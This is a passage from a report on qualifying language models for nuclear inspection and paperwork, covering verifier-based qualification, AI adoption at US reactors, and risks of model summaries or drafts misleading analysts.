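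The new cracks must also differ enough from published examples for the test to be fair, and the operator must keep the recordings away from the supplier. ENIQ also expects a description of the training data that shows it covers the relevant flaws and contains no harmful bias. An operator could describe any further training on its own scans, but not the supplier's earlier training. It is not yet clear whether examiners would accept a larger blind test in place of the missing description.

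Annex 22 would require a record of which features of an image led to a decision. A language model's explanation of its reasoning cannot supply this record. Drapeau points out that such an explanation is only more generated text, and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Qualifying the verifier instead

An operator might leave the language model unqualified and qualify only the verifier that checks its findings. In principle, this would work if the verifier also did a complete, qualified search of its own, because the inspection would then not depend on the language model to find flaws. If the verifier checked only the model's list, it would not catch flaws the model had missed, so the inspection would still depend on the model.

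As ENIQ identified, the model's answer can also influence the person verifying it. Drapeau proposes qualifying a specific person with a specific system and version for one defined task, and repeating the assessment when any of these changes. The test would include known types of error, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This proposal resembles the combined test at Ringhals, but no regulator appears to have used it to approve a language model.

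### Support work in US nuclear plants

Permitted use is much broader outside credited inspection. Nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and most have taken it, according to an October report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). In August, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant it had tested at Constellation Energy plants. Another company, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners, including at least one reactor developer as well as operating plants.

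Nuclearn's products search large collections of records, help prepare regulatory paperwork and find how a plant solved a similar problem before. IEEE Spectrum reports that the language models from both companies are supervised by people and are not used in plant operations. Their wide adoption is therefore evidence that plants find them useful for documents, but not that they can read an ultrasonic scan.

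National laboratories are studying whether language models can help with more demanding paperwork. Before a plant changes a procedure or piece of equipment, it must determine whether the change requires an amendment to its licence. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) investigated whether language models could speed up this work by interpreting the plant's technical specifications. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, by Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, examines which parts of such work a model can automate and where it makes mistakes.

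The use of language models for licensing documents is disputed. Guerra and Khlaaf oppose generating these documents with language models in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Paperwork can also affect safety in a factory. Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

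Searching and drafting by a language model can become part of credited work without anyone deciding that they should. For example, if a model summarises a weld's history before an analyst reads the new scan, and describes an old signal as harmless geometry, the analyst may dismiss a growing crack. This happened at Palisades without any AI. The operator can reduce the risk by withholding the summary until the analyst has recorded a first reading.

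Drafting the final report carries a similar risk. If the analyst measures a depth of 2.4 mm and the model writes 1.4 mm, a failed weld can appear acceptable. Annex 22 defines work that directly affects data integrity as critical, so even a drafting tool could fall under the ban if it wrote such values into a medicine maker's official records. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the location, size and disposition from the analyst's signed record, and for the language model to draft only the surrounding text.
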